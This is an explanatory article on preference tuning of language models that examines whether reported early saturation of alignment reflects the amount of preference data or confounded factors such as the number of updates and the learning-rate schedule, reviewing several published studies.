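# Separating data quantity from optimization progress in preference-tuning scaling claims

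## What is preference tuning, and what else changes when a run gets more data?

Preference tuning is the stage of language-model training in which a model learns from judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, then tune it to answer questions and follow instructions the way people want. The judgements may come from human annotators or from another model. Human judgements are especially slow and expensive to collect, so it matters how many a developer needs.

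Several studies report that models need less preference data than developers use. They find that alignment saturates early, with a model getting most of its improvement from a small share of the data and little from the rest. But a run with more data usually differs from a run with less in other ways too. It updates the model's weights more times, is at a different point in its planned sequence of step sizes, and probably covers more kinds of prompt. A curve of quality against data may reflect any of these differences, and you can't tell which from the curve alone.

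### From demonstrations to preferences

Preference tuning normally starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce good answers that developers provide for a set of prompts. Writing good answers is hard, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the SFT model writes two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the one they prefer. The prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ form one preference pair for training (the subscripts stand for winner and loser).

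The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which takes two further steps. Developers first train a reward model, a separate model that gives any response a numerical score $r(x,y)$. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

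Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices the annotators made.

Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model, which in this role goes by the name of the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards responses with higher scores. The usual objective has a brake built in:

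$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is computed by sampling many responses from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for each response to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model would rarely write. The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on responses somewhat like those in its training data, and because a policy trained without the penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The coefficient $\beta$ (beta)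 sets the strength of the penalty.

In this pipeline, "more preference data" means more pairs for the reward model. The policy is then trained on prompts, for a length the developer can choose separately. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model stage, which is one reason the question of data versus training length is especially pressing for DPO.

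### The DPO loss, and what beta does in it

DPO trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues arrive at it by a change of variables. The RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

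$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Turned around, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to work out. But it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Put what remains into the loss for a reward model, and the result is the DPO loss. It is easiest to read with a short name for the change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference model, $h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$:

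$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The loss compares how much more likely the preferred response has become, relative to the reference model, with how much more likely the rejected response has become. It falls as the gap between the two widens. When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

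Suppose training has raised the log-probability of a preferred response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected response by 5, widening the gap between them by 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original paper, the loss on that pair is about 0.31. With $\beta = 0.01$ it is about 0.64, only slightly below its starting value, and the policy would have to move much further to fit the pair equally well. A small $\beta$ permits a large departure from the reference model in this sense. The gradient, which determines how the model's weights change to lower the loss, also scales each pair's contribution. The scaling factor is large when the policy ranks the two responses wrongly and small when it ranks them correctly by a wide margin, so a pair that the policy has learned well contributes little when it is repeated.

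$\beta$ only roughly controls the KL divergence between a policy and its reference model. The DPO loss neither measures nor caps this divergence, which also depends on the size and number of the policy's updates. $\beta$ itself rescales the gradient, as Kruzhilov (2026) shows in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*.

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model from the open-weight Qwen3 family many times on the same preference pairs, for the same number of updates, varying only $\beta$ and the learning rate. The best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points (a chess-style rating, here fitted to a judge model's pairwise verdicts). The whole improvement from DPO over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below where it had started. Any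 curve of quality against data quantity therefore reflects one particular choice of settings, and a different choice could shift it by more than the effect it is meant to show.

### Batches, updates and the learning rate

An update is one change to the model's weights. For each update, the optimizer (the training algorithm) computes the gradient of the loss on a batch, which is a fixed number of training examples, and uses that gradient to adjust the weights. The learning rate scales the size of each adjustment. An epoch is one full pass through the training set.

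Most recipes vary the learning rate over a run according to a schedule. The rate rises from zero to a peak during a short opening phase, the warmup, and then decays. Under a cosine schedule, it falls slowly along a curve, often to a tenth of its peak. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) examines an alternative that holds the rate at its peak for most of the run and then lowers it quickly to zero in a closing phase, the cooldown. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) defines the cooldown fraction as the share of the run spent in cooldown. At a fraction of one, the entire run after warmup is cooldown, and the rate falls in a straight line from its peak to zero. This is called the linear schedule, which is common in preference tuning and is used by Mahadik and colleagues.

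Cosine and linear schedules both require the researcher to choose the length of the run before it starts. Suppose a researcher plans a run of 500 updates and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, after 50. The learning rate is still high at that point because 450 updates remain. In a run planned to end after 50 updates, the rate would have reached zero by then. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) states that under cosine decay, a checkpoint halfway through one planned decay is not equivalent to a checkpoint from a run with a different planned length. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), a study of image models, notes that with linear decay, each training length a researcher wants to measure needs its own run from scratch.

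Pretraining experiments provide evidence that the difference is real. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, the lowest loss at any given number of updates always came from the cosine schedule whose length matched that number. Checkpoints from longer schedules had higher loss at the same point, so they underestimated what the model could have reached with that much data. These experiments don't show whether the effect is as large in preference tuning, where runs are far shorter and start from a capable model.

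The remaining piece is bookkeeping:

$$\text{updates} = \frac{\text{distinct examples} \times \text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}}$$

The numerator is the number of presentations, that is, examples shown in training with repeats counted each time. Batch size means the effective batch. Mahadik and colleagues, for example, put one pair on each of eight processors and add up the gradients of sixteen such rounds before each update, which makes 128. On UltraFeedback, a public set of preference data, they trained on 60,000 pairs for one epoch, and the identity gives their reported 469 updates. On a larger set, Dolci-Instruct-DPO, they report about 2,031. (The 258,622 pairs they trained on would give 2,021. The reported figure fits the 259,922 pairs they had before they set some aside for validation. The discrepancy is harmless.)

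When the batch size and number of epochs are held constant, four times the preference pairs means four times the updates, even if the researcher meant to vary only the data. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (Tissue, Wang and Wang, 2024) uses training steps to quantify the amount of data because, according to a footnote, the two are typically proportional. That is a reasonable shorthand for pretraining with a constant batch size and fresh text throughout, but it can't show whether an improvement came from more data or more updates.

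The ratio of pairs to updates varies across studies, and even within one. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trains models through several DPO stages in sequence. A stage on one dataset takes up to 9,000 pairs at a batch size of 32, or about 281 updates. A stage on UltraFeedback takes 7,000 pairs at a batch size of 8, or 875 updates. The UltraFeedback stage has fewer pairs but about three times as many updates, so which stage has "more training" depends on whether one counts pairs or updates.

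### What "saturates early" could mean

Saturation is the point after which more of some factor brings no measurable gain. The claim that alignment saturates early leaves out the factor, which could be any of at least three things.

A run that gets more data may include more distinct examples. If adding pairs that the model has not trained on leaves quality unchanged when the number of updates and the schedule are held constant, developers are paying for annotations they do not need.

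Quality may level off because of the number of updates. If training continues on a given set of pairs, quality eventually stops rising. A developer who believes this explanation should end runs sooner to save computing time, but still wouldn't know how many pairs to buy, because the same 500 updates might improve the model more with fresh pairs than with old ones.

A gain from more data could also come from more diverse prompts. One way to test this is to draw the same number of pairs from a wider range of prompts and see whether results improve. The number of pairs is a poor measure of diversity. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used 25,000 opening fragments of film reviews as prompts, sampled four completions for each, and formed all six possible pairs from each set of four. This gave them 150,000 distinct pairs but only 25,000 prompts. With one pair per prompt, the dataset would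 have been a sixth of the size and covered the same prompts.

None of these claims implies another. A model might learn all it can from 50 updates' worth of narrow data and still gain from training on a new kind of prompt. The claims also lead to different recommendations, and the consequences of getting them wrong differ. A developer who stops a run too soon can restart it, but one who cuts the annotation budget may lose the pairs about rare and dangerous requests.

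It is usually unclear which claim a published curve supports. Khera, Ghosh and Dutta (2024), in *Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models via Data Sampling*, plot win rates against the percentage of data used and find a quick rise followed by a plateau, but their points are checkpoints from a single epoch, where data, updates and schedule phase all advance together. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, also use checkpoints from one epoch, and report that many loosely constrained runs peak within the first quarter of the data and then get worse. That decline is over-optimization, which is different from a plateau, though the two can look alike on a coarse curve.

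### Four runs

For example, a run might train for one epoch on 64,000 preference pairs with a batch size of 128, which gives 500 updates. The learning rate falls linearly from a peak $p$ to zero, with no warmup. These numbers are close to the UltraFeedback recipe above. A researcher who wants to know how good the model would be with a tenth of the data could compare the full run with three ways of using the same 6,400 pairs.

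| Run | Distinct pairs | Presentations | Updates | Summed learning rate | Final learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Checkpoint at 10% of the full run | 6,400 | 6,400 | 50 | about 47.5p | 0.9p |
| (b) Separate run, one epoch | 6,400 | 6,400 | 50 | about 25p | zero |
| (c) Separate run, ten epochs | 6,400 | 64,000 | 500 | about 250p | zero |
| (d) Full run, one epoch | 64,000 | 64,000 | 500 | about 250p | zero |

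The summed learning rate is the learning rate added up over all updates. When the rate falls linearly, the sum is the number of updates times the average of the first and last rates, so for checkpoint (a) it is 50 × 0.95p. Tissue and colleagues treat this sum as a rough measure of how far the weights have travelled. The table also includes the final rate because, in their formula for pretraining loss, lowering the learning rate brings an improvement beyond that from the distance travelled.

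The checkpoint (a) and the short run (b) have trained on the same pairs, once each, for the same number of updates, but they are at different phases of the learning-rate schedule. At the checkpoint the learning rate has barely begun to fall, while the short run has completed its cooldown. It is not obvious in advance which should be better. The checkpoint has travelled almost twice as far. The short run's learning rate fell ten times as steeply, and the term for that effect in the formula of Tissue and colleagues is ten times as large. They fitted the formula to pretraining runs of many thousands of updates, so it gives at most the direction of each effect here. The pretraining evidence would favour the short run. For a policy prone to over-optimization, travelling about half as far might also be an advantage, or it might leave the model undertrained.

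The repeated run (c) has a larger update budget than the short run (b), with ten times as many updates and ten times the summed learning rate. Both runs use the same pairs and end with a learning rate of zero. A further run of 500 updates with a peak learning rate of p/10 would separate the effect of the number of updates from that of the summed learning rate.

The relevant comparison for the value of annotations is between the repeated run (c) and the full run (d). Both have the same number of updates and presentations, and the same summed and final learning rates, but the repeated run shows 6,400 pairs ten times each, while the full run shows 64,000 pairs once each. If the two models are equally good, the other 57,600 pairs added nothing that repetition could not supply. If the full run is better, distinct data mattered, though the gain might come from the new prompts rather than from the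 number of pairs. One more run could settle that by using 6,400 prompts with five sampled responses each. Each set of five responses forms ten possible pairs, which gives 64,000 distinct pairs on no more prompts than the repeated run used.

The comparisons that come most naturally are less clean. To set the short run (b) against the full run (d), as a researcher does who trains one model for each size of dataset, is to change updates and distinct data at once. To set the checkpoint (a) against the full run (d), as a researcher does who saves checkpoints along one run, is to change the schedule phase as well. The difference between checkpoint and full run is the sum of the three separate steps:

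$$Q_d - Q_a = (Q_b - Q_a) + (Q_c - Q_b) + (Q_d - Q_c)$$

where $Q$ is whatever measure of quality the researcher uses. A sum can be close to zero because its parts are, or because they cancel. Some invented win rates show how badly this can mislead. Suppose that runs (a) to (d) score 60, 60, 61 and 61. Then nothing matters much after the first 50 updates, and the extra pairs were a waste of money. Now suppose they score 60, 62, 55 and 61. The checkpoint and the full run have exactly the same scores as before. But here ten passes over a small dataset cost the model seven points, and fresh pairs win back six of them. The extra data were what made a run of 500 updates safe. Separate runs for each dataset size would not have revealed this either, since (b) and (d) differ by a single point in both cases.

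The table omits the combination of many distinct pairs with few updates. The bookkeeping identity rules it out at this batch size, because 50 updates allow only 6,400 presentations. A researcher could reach it with a batch of 1,280, but a larger batch gives less noisy gradients and may need a different learning rate, which would introduce another difference between runs. So the value of distinct data at 500 updates, which (c) and (d) measure, may differ from its value at 50. Measuring the value at 50 updates requires smaller sets, such as 640 pairs for ten epochs against 6,400 pairs for one.

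The comparison also depends on the warmup rule. Suppose warmup takes up the first tenth of every run, as in the recipe of Mahadik and colleagues. The checkpoint then falls exactly at the peak, after 50 updates of warmup, with a summed rate of about 25p. The short run, with its own warmup of five updates, also sums to about 25p, so the comparison isolates the shape of the schedule much better than it did before. Suppose instead that warmup lasts a fixed 150 updates, the default in the original DPO paper. The short run never gets past a third of its peak rate, and neither has the full run at that point, so (a) and (b) are the same model. The warmup rule therefore affects what a small-data run tests, but papers usually give it in an appendix, if at all.

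The table also holds the peak rate $p$ constant, which may not be neutral. Mahadik and colleagues searched the same small grid of settings on both of their datasets. For models of eight and fourteen billion parameters, the best peak rate was 0.000001 on Dolci, with about 2,031 updates, and 0.000004 on UltraFeedback, with 469. Under their schedule the summed rate is half the number of updates times the peak, which is about 0.0010 on Dolci and 0.0009 on UltraFeedback. The total distance is nearly the same even though the runs differ greatly in length, as one would expect if short runs need a higher peak to get as far as long ones. It could also be a coincidence, because the datasets differ in content, the best $\beta$ differed too, and 0.000004 was the highest rate in the grid, so the true optimum on UltraFeedback may be higher. If short runs do need a higher peak, a short run at the long run's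 peak rate is at a disadvantage unrelated to its number of pairs, and a fair comparison would tune the rate for each run separately.

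## What did the studies that report early saturation measure?

Most of the evidence that alignment saturates early dates from 2024. That year, three research groups scored checkpoints saved during a training run, and a fourth trained a separate model for each dataset size. Most later studies also use separate runs. None of these studies compares repeated passes over a small set of preference pairs with a single pass over a large set for the same number of updates, so none directly measures the benefit of the extra pairs. The conclusions each study can support depend on what else changed as the amount of data increased.

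### A plateau within one epoch

The clearest-looking plateau comes from Khera and colleagues, who tuned Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, using KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization). KTO does without pairs. Each training example is a prompt with a single response and a label, desirable or undesirable, so one preference pair yields two examples. Like DPO, the method works with $h_\theta(y)$, the change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference model. It compares this change with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of the KL divergence between the two models, and assigns the response a value:

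$$v(y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y) - z_0]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0 - h_\theta(y)]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Training raises this value, which makes desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let a developer count one kind more heavily. Because $\sigma$ is flat at both ends, a response has little influence on training once the policy handles it well. Unlike in DPO, it also has little influence while the policy handles it very badly.

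The researchers trained for one epoch on each of three public datasets. GPT-4o, acting as judge, compared the answers from each checkpoint with the datasets' own target answers. These are the win rates in per cent, averaged over three random seeds:

| Share of the epoch | Anthropic Golden HH (85,074 examples) | UltraFeedback (122,270 examples) | OpenAssistant (28,334 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
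| Before training | 18.3 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 78.7 | 17.1 | 15.2 |
| 25% | 81.3 | 23.7 | 10.4 |
| 50% | 81.6 | 24.0 | 17.5 |
| 75% | 83.2 | 27.5 | 21.7 |
| 100% | 82.7 | 26.9 | 24.7 |

On the Anthropic data, 94% of the total improvement had occurred by the first checkpoint. On UltraFeedback, half had occurred by the first checkpoint and 84% by the second. On OpenAssistant, by contrast, the win rate fell between the 10% and 25% points of the epoch, then rose and was still rising in the last quarter.

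To these scores Khera and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

$$R(x) = r - (r-a)\,e^{-bx}$$

where $x$ is the percentage of the data used, $a$ the starting win rate, $r$ the ceiling and $b$ the speed of approach. Any such curve levels off if $b$ is positive, so fitting it assumes a plateau and can't establish one. The ceilings are a problem too. For all three datasets, the published $r$ equals the highest win rate observed, to the fourth decimal place, and the best score so far is a poor guide to the best score possible.

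Even at face value, the fits differ on how early saturation comes. A curve of this form completes 90% of its rise at $x = \ln(10)/b$, which is 8% of the Anthropic data, 42% of UltraFeedback and 115% of OpenAssistant (more than the whole dataset). A straight line fits the six OpenAssistant scores better than the published curve does, with summed squared errors of about 28 for the line and 41 for the curve.

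Much of the early improvement may have little to do with preferences. Mistral-7B is a pretrained model, and the paper describes no SFT stage before KTO. In one sample output from before training, the model responds to a question about returning to live in Israel with what look like posts from an internet forum. Such a model can raise its win rate a great deal just by learning to answer like an assistant, which may take few examples of any kind. Khera and colleagues saw the same early rise with the larger Llama-30B, but found no significant improvement from alignment in five other models, which they suspect had already trained on similar data. Four of the five (Alpaca-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly-6B and Vicuna-7B) had already learned to follow instructions, which fits the idea that the steep early rise comes mostly from learning to do so. The fifth, Pythia-6.9B, had not, so this can't be the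 whole explanation.

Along these curves, the number of examples seen and the number of updates increased together, and the learning-rate schedule advanced with them unless the rate was constant. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives a batch size, a learning rate or a schedule, and the schedule affects the shape of the curve. If the rate fell linearly from its peak to zero with no warmup, the first quarter of the epoch would account for 44% of the summed learning rate and the last quarter for 6%. Quality could then flatten towards the end even if the last examples were as useful as the first, because the weights would hardly be moving. Lowering the rate can also improve a model by itself, so the schedule might instead make the later examples look more useful than they were. Under a constant rate, each quarter would account for 25%, and the flattening would be harder to dismiss as an effect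 of optimization.

The paper also gives win rates for models described as trained on random subsets of about 10% of the data, but these are probably the same models as the 10% checkpoints. The average win rates are identical to four decimal places on all three datasets (78.7257, 15.2327 and 17.1336), and separate runs would almost never agree so closely. If the subset models had been trained in their own runs, with their own schedules, comparing them with the checkpoints would have isolated the effect of the schedule.

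This matters for the paper's other main claim, that well-chosen subsets beat random ones. With 10% of UltraFeedback, the paper's selection method, ISA, which looks for diverse and informative examples, reached a win rate of 25.2%, against 17.1% for the random baseline and 26.9% for the full dataset. If the ISA run finished its schedule while the baseline was a checkpoint with most of its schedule remaining, some of the eight-point advantage may come from the schedule. Two rival selection methods also beat the random baseline on every dataset, which is consistent with either better selection or a schedule effect.

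The strongest result for early saturation is on the Anthropic data, where a run on 3.5% of the examples, chosen by ISA, scored 84.9%, compared with 82.7% for the full epoch. About 3,000 examples were evidently enough for this recipe and test. The paper doesn't address whether all 85,000 could do better under a recipe tuned for them.

### A peak that depends on beta

In their 2024 study of over-optimization, Rafailov and colleagues found a peak where KTO had shown a plateau. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs, seven values of $\beta$ and three loss functions. Each loss is a function of the same quantity, $u = \beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]$:

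- DPO uses $-\log\sigma(u)$, which never quite stops pushing the two responses apart.
- SLiC uses $\max(0, 1-u)$, which stops pushing once $u$ reaches one.
- IPO uses $(u-1)^2$, which pulls the gap back if it overshoots.

GPT-4 judged the summaries on 256 held-out prompts. Most of the loosely constrained runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model peaked at the 25% checkpoint, then declined while the KL divergence kept growing.

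With a batch size of 128, the epoch has about 719 updates, so the best checkpoint, at 25% of the data, came after about 180. The first 150 were warmup, so the policy had trained at the full learning rate for only about 30 updates when it scored best. The paper mentions no decay after the warmup. If the rate stayed at its peak, the first quarter of the data accounts for only about 16% of the summed learning rate, compared with 44% under the linear schedule above. "A quarter of the data" can therefore mean very different amounts of optimization. The checkpoints are also far apart, so the true peak could be some distance from the 25% mark.

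This study varied $\beta$ and the loss, which makes it more informative than a single curve. At any given checkpoint, runs with different values of $\beta$ had seen the same number of pairs, over the same number of updates, and were at the same point in the schedule. Yet the early peak appeared mainly in the loosely constrained runs. The largest model showed little or no over-optimization when trained with IPO, while the smallest began to decline almost immediately under all three losses. If the peak marked how much preference data a model can use, it shouldn't depend so heavily on a setting that doesn't change the data. Even if 23,000 pairs were enough for the loosest runs, a developer couldn't conclude much about the dataset from that.

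Repetition cannot explain the decline in this study, because each pair appeared only once. Quality fell even with a steady supply of new pairs, which suggests that new data alone do not prevent a decline in a long run, at least with these models and settings. But the study has no run that repeats the first 23,000 pairs for the remaining 540 updates. Such a run might have declined much faster, which would mean that the new pairs slowed the decline.

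### More prompts at a constant learning rate

Performance also plateaus early in the older pipeline, in which a policy learns from a reward model's scores. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, collected more than 200,000 prompts and trained the nine-billion-parameter GLM4-9B with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), then the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this purpose. They kept the learning rate constant. On most reasoning benchmarks, including mathematics and programming, performance rose quickly at first and then barely changed, while the reward kept rising.

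With a constant learning rate, a checkpoint is the same model as a run that ends there, so an unfinished decay can't explain the plateau. However, no checkpoint has had a cooldown, and any of them might have scored higher with one. A constant rate also doesn't separate the number of prompts from the number of updates. Each update used responses to 128 prompts, so one pass through 200,000 prompts takes about 1,560 updates, and scores that plateau as prompts increase also plateau as updates increase.

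More importantly, the horizontal axis of this curve counts prompts, not preference data, because none of the 200,000 prompts came with judgements. At most, the plateau suggests that the policy needed fewer prompts or fewer updates.

The rising reward shows that the policy was still getting better at what the reward model measured, so the optimizer had not stalled. Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccuracies in the reward model caused the early saturation, and another of their results fits this explanation. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks shrank from 4.4 to 1.9 percentage points as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters, as one might expect if the reward model were less useful for improving a stronger policy.

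*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports a contrasting result. The developers ran reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model for 2,300 steps, with many of the rewards coming from automatic checks of the answers. Performance had not fully levelled off when they stopped for lack of computing power. The models and prompts differ from those in the studies that report early saturation, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that an early plateau is not a general feature of policy training.

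Hou and colleagues also ran one experiment with a fixed number of updates. They sampled 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 responses per prompt and enlarged the batch in proportion, so every run also used the same number of prompts. More responses generally helped, with most of the gain between one and four. With the smaller of two reward models, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 50.7 before reinforcement learning to 52.3 with four responses per prompt and 53.0 with sixteen. With the larger reward model, the average was 53.5 with four responses and 53.6 with sixteen. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, sixteen responses made the model noticeably worse.

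So extra responses can help when the number of updates is fixed, but the benefit of adding more drops off quickly. Because the number of updates was fixed, the run with sixteen responses also had a batch sixteen times as large as the run with one. Hou and colleagues note that the faster rise in reward with more responses could come from the larger batch or from a more accurate estimate of the reward, and their design doesn't separate the two. Unlike preference pairs, the extra responses need no annotator, because the policy writes them and the reward model scores them.

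### A separate run for each dataset size

Training a new model on each subset avoids relying on checkpoints whose training schedules are unfinished. Bernardelle and Demartini (2024), in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, pooled three public datasets and kept 67,248 pairs for training. They drew random subsets of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, and used DPO to train a separate copy of OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B on each. They did this with three seeds, producing 15 models. A judge model compared each tuned model with the original on the 80 two-turn questions in MT-Bench. They measured improvement as the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

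Improvement generally increased with more data, apart from a marked dip at 60% and a rebound after it, so the curve doesn't show early saturation. Results varied most across seeds in the middle of the range, where one run diverged from the other two. Bernardelle and Demartini interpret the dip as a sign that the particular pairs in a subset matter. That may be right, but with 80 questions a few changed verdicts can move the score by several points, and three seeds are too few to tell whether the dip came from the choice of pairs or from noise in the evaluation. They also mention a levelling-off near the full dataset, citing the judge's increased number of ties there, but one reversal at the last of five points is weak evidence for a threshold.

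The paper doesn't give the number of epochs, batch size or learning-rate schedule, but it reports that training took about two hours on the smallest datasets and up to a day on the largest. The larger subsets therefore evidently brought more optimization as well as more pairs, and the rise in quality could come from either. This is the comparison between runs (b) and (d) in the four-run example.

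The researchers also repeated the experiment on each source dataset alone, and here the results are more revealing:

| Training data | Pairs available for training | Best improvement | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara (conversations) | 6,048 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Orca pairs (questions and answers) | 10,320 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| UltraFeedback (questions and answers) | 50,880 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| All three combined | 67,248 | 19.1 | 15.4 |

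The mixture is only about a third larger than UltraFeedback, but its best improvement is more than twice as large. If its improvement averaged 15.35 points over the five subset sizes and never exceeded 19.13, the three smallest subsets must have averaged at least 12.8. At least one of those models, trained on no more than about 40,300 pairs, therefore did clearly better than any model trained on up to 50,880 pairs from UltraFeedback.

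The number of pairs and the length of training do not readily explain that difference, since the mixed runs used fewer pairs and were presumably shorter. The variety of prompts or the quality of the added responses might explain it. However, the effect is surprisingly large for a mixture that is three-quarters UltraFeedback, and a replication on a bigger test would be welcome.

A later experiment on programming looks at first like firmer support for saturation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focused-DPO*, modified the DPO loss to put extra weight on the part of a program where correct and incorrect versions diverge. Their main experiments use 5,000 training examples. To see whether the amount mattered, they also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B on half and on twice as many, and concluded that more data brought no significant improvement. Converting their pass rates on the two stricter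 benchmarks into numbers of solved problems gives:

| Training examples | HumanEval+ (164 problems) | MBPP+ (378 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 270 |
| 2,500 | 139 | 272 |
| 5,000 | 144 | 288 |
| 10,000 | 144 | 286 |

Training on 2,500 examples produced almost no improvement. Nearly all of the gain appeared when the dataset was doubled to 5,000, and increasing it to 10,000 added nothing. A developer who had trained only on the smallest set might have decided that the method was useless. With only three dataset sizes, it is hard to say more about the curve than that it is flat at both ends.

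The number of updates also varied here and is difficult to reconstruct. Each run lasted up to ten epochs under a linear schedule, so the planned number of presentations ranged from 25,000 to 100,000, depending on the size of the set. Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run, which may have come early in one run and late in another. The model trained on the largest set could therefore have received more or fewer updates than the model trained on the middle set.

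The selection rule is a sensible guard against overtraining, but it relies on validation loss to indicate quality. Rafailov and colleagues found little relation between loss and win rate in their DPO runs. The effect of 10,000 examples therefore depends on where the rule stopped the run, and a different rule might have given a different result.

### Dataset size as a control on training length

*Olmo 3* tuned the size of its preference dataset, along with the learning rate, to get the best model, not to find out how much preference data a model needs. It calls dataset size an important hyperparameter because "early stopping is important for performant preference tuning". Every run lasted one epoch, so training on a smaller dataset meant stopping sooner.

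In the sweep, the best stopping point depended on the test. Scores on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests, and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, peaked near 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition were still rising. For the seven-billion-parameter Instruct model, the DPO stage raised AlpacaEval from 21.8 to 43.3, ZebraLogic from 18.0 to 28.4 and AIME 2024 from 6.7 to 23.5.

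Any claim of saturation that rests on one measure of quality can miss gains on others. Khera and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues, and Bernardelle and Demartini all relied on a judge model's preferences between answers. AlpacaEval alone would have suggested that the Olmo 3 data stopped helping at around 100,000 pairs, and would have missed the continuing gains in mathematics.

The supposed saturation points also vary widely in absolute terms: about 5,000 examples in the programming experiment, 8,500 KTO examples on the Anthropic data, 23,000 pairs in the loosest summarization runs and at least 75,000 pairs for Olmo 3. One shouldn't expect agreement across different models, tasks and datasets, but a fifteenfold spread gives little reason to believe there is a typical amount of preference data beyond which alignment stops improving.

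The Olmo 3 sweep also needs careful interpretation because its data is unusual. For the reasoning models, the developers made each pair by taking the preferred response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Further supervised training on the Qwen3 32B responses made their model worse, but training on the pairs improved it. Because the contrast is broadly similar in all such pairs, a policy might learn it quickly and then start to exaggerate it, which would produce an early peak even if varied human judgements would not. The Instruct dataset used in the sweep has a wider range of pairs but includes many of this type.

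A larger dataset meant both more distinct pairs and more updates, so the peak could reflect either. The developers searched over both learning rate and run length, and lowering either one reduces total optimization. This suggests that they attribute the declines on some benchmarks to the extra updates. Mahadik and colleagues' finding that a longer run on Olmo 3's preference data did best with a lower peak learning rate is consistent with that explanation. But if scores fell because of too much optimization, the peak isn't evidence that the remaining pairs were redundant. A developer could train on all of the pairs at a lower learning rate or in larger batches, and might do better than with either the small dataset or the original long run.

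### Newer comparisons with a fixed recipe or a fixed number of updates

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares open DPO datasets under a fixed training procedure and reports that UltraMix, a curated mixture, outperforms larger individual datasets. This is good evidence that a well-chosen smaller dataset can beat a larger one. It is weaker evidence about the effect of quantity, because a fixed procedure usually gives a smaller dataset fewer updates. If training on the larger datasets continued past the policy's best point, UltraMix would have an advantage unrelated to its curation.

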